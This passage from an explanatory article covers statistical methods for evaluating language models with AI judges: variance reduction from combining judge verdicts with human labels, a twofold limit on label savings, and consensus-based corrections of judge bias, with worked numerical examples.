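With w = 0, the estimate uses only the labels, and with w = 1, it is the same as before. For any fixed w, the estimate is right on average, because both samples are random and the two judge averages have the same expected value. The choice of w therefore affects only the uncertainty. When N is very large, the variance is

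variance = [Var(label) − 2w × Cov(label, verdict) + w² × Var(verdict)] / n

This is smallest when w = Cov(label, verdict) / Var(verdict). Substituting that value gives

variance = Var(label) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where *ρ* is the correlation between labels and verdicts. Labels alone would give Var(label) / n, so the judge's contribution is equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). In the example, the best w is 0.83 and ρ² is about 0.67, which makes 200 labels worth about 600.

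Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples if it uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions. The judge's bias also has to be measured separately for each system, since it can vary. Any bias in the labels carries over to the corrected score.

### The limit of a twofold saving

The saving is smaller for the systems that developers most want to evaluate. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half when

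0.5 ≤ judge's agreement rate ≤ system's true score

If a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, then on questions with two possible answers it can at most double the value of the labels, however many verdicts it provides. This is likely to be the case when the system is a new model that is better than existing ones.

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of items and a judge agrees with the labels on 90%. The judge marks 10% of the answers as failures, but only half of those are real failures. It also misses an equal number of real failures, so its average score is exactly right. But its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.44 with the labels, so 100 labels plus unlimited verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 125 labels alone. Estimating this system's score to within 2 points would take about 860 labels without the judge and about 690 with it. Even with the maximum reduction,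 it would take 430, and every other system would need its own labels.

An agreement rate does not guarantee any saving in labels. A judge that passed a random 90% of this system's answers would agree with the labels on 82% of them and have no bias on average, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were correct. The limit did not apply in the earlier example, where 200 labels could be worth 600, because A's true win rate was 49%, far below the judge's 90% agreement.

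For the same reason, the theorem does not usually apply to win rates between closely matched systems, but the reduction in labels needed can still be modest. If a system wins half its comparisons and the judge agrees with the labels 85% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, adding the judge's verdicts is equivalent to having 1.96 times as many labels. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MT-Bench verdicts, the reduction was close to twofold for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded twofold only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

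They also replaced each right-or-wrong verdict on MMLU with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the system's answer. This increased the saving to slightly more than twofold for Llama 3 70B. For Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, the saving also increased but stayed below twofold.

Larger savings in labels are possible when judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit rises to fourfold. A specialised judge might achieve this for some tasks. Choosing which items to label can also help, for example by sampling separately from groups of similar items. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, however, this rarely raised the saving above twofold for the best systems.

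### Correcting judges towards their consensus

Some methods avoid labels by comparing judges with each other. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge *k* a weight *γ*:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k × (s_i − s_j)

The fit estimates the systems' scores *s* and the judges' weights together. A judge that consistently follows the shared ranking gets a large weight, while one whose choices look random gets a weight near zero. In one group of eight judges, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 3.5.

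With ten judges and 20 Chatbot Arena models, weighting raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu, Tan and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude v1 scored 0.725, with almost identical confidence intervals, so the new order at the top is weak evidence for the method.

The weights measure how closely each judge agrees with the estimated ranking, not how accurate the judge is. Suppose three judges rank systems mainly by length and a fourth ranks them by accuracy, which is unrelated to length. The estimated ranking will follow length, the fourth judge's choices will look random, and the method will give little weight to the only judge without the bias. The model assumes that judges make independent errors given their weights, and the researchers leave shared biases to future work.

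*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each judge's verdicts. It starts with Elo ratings, which go up or down after each comparison, and by more when the result is surprising. A small neural network changes the size of each update and replaces the win or loss with a partial score. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. The researchers train the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

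On 100 new prompts with human labels, the adjustment reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% on average and raised their average correlation with the human ranking from 0.65 to 0.81. It also reduced self-preference. Judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it before the adjustment, and from 15% below to 4% above afterwards.

Like a majority vote, consensus removes bias only if the judges lean in different directions. If two judges overrate a system by 6 points and 1 point and a third underrates it by 4, their average bias is 1 point, so moving all three to the average reduces the total error from 11 points to 3. If they instead overrate it by 6, 4 and 2 points, the average is 4 and the total error stays at 12. The judges now agree perfectly, but all overrate the system by 4 points, including the one that was previously off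 by only 2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for long answers, would survive and might grow stronger.

Human votes can reveal such a bias if the method lets them change the judges' consensus. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of combining the verdicts of 21 judges with a small number of human comparisons. The anchored version first estimates the judges' shared ranking, then uses the human votes to set how strongly to apply it. The votes can widen or narrow the gaps between systems or reverse the whole order, but they cannot move an individual system that all the judges overrate. The adaptive version estimates the ranking from the judges' verdicts and the human votes together, so the votes can change an individual system's position.

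Anchoring is useful when human votes are scarce because it leaves much less to estimate. According to Cai and colleagues' theory, anchoring a ranking of 20 systems has a lower expected error than using human votes alone when the number of votes times the prediction error per vote that the consensus cannot remove is below roughly 9. If that error is 0.01 on the log scale used to fit the model, anchoring is better up to about 900 votes. Beyond that, the flaws in the consensus outweigh the benefit. Anchoring can reduce the number of human votes needed by more than Dorner and colleagues' twofold limit because that limit applies to unbiased methods, and anchoring accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

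On Chatbot Arena data, both versions came close to the ranking from separate human votes, even with few human labels. When the researchers limited the judges to 2,000 verdicts in total, adding human votes barely improved the anchored ranking but kept bringing the adaptive ranking closer to the human one.
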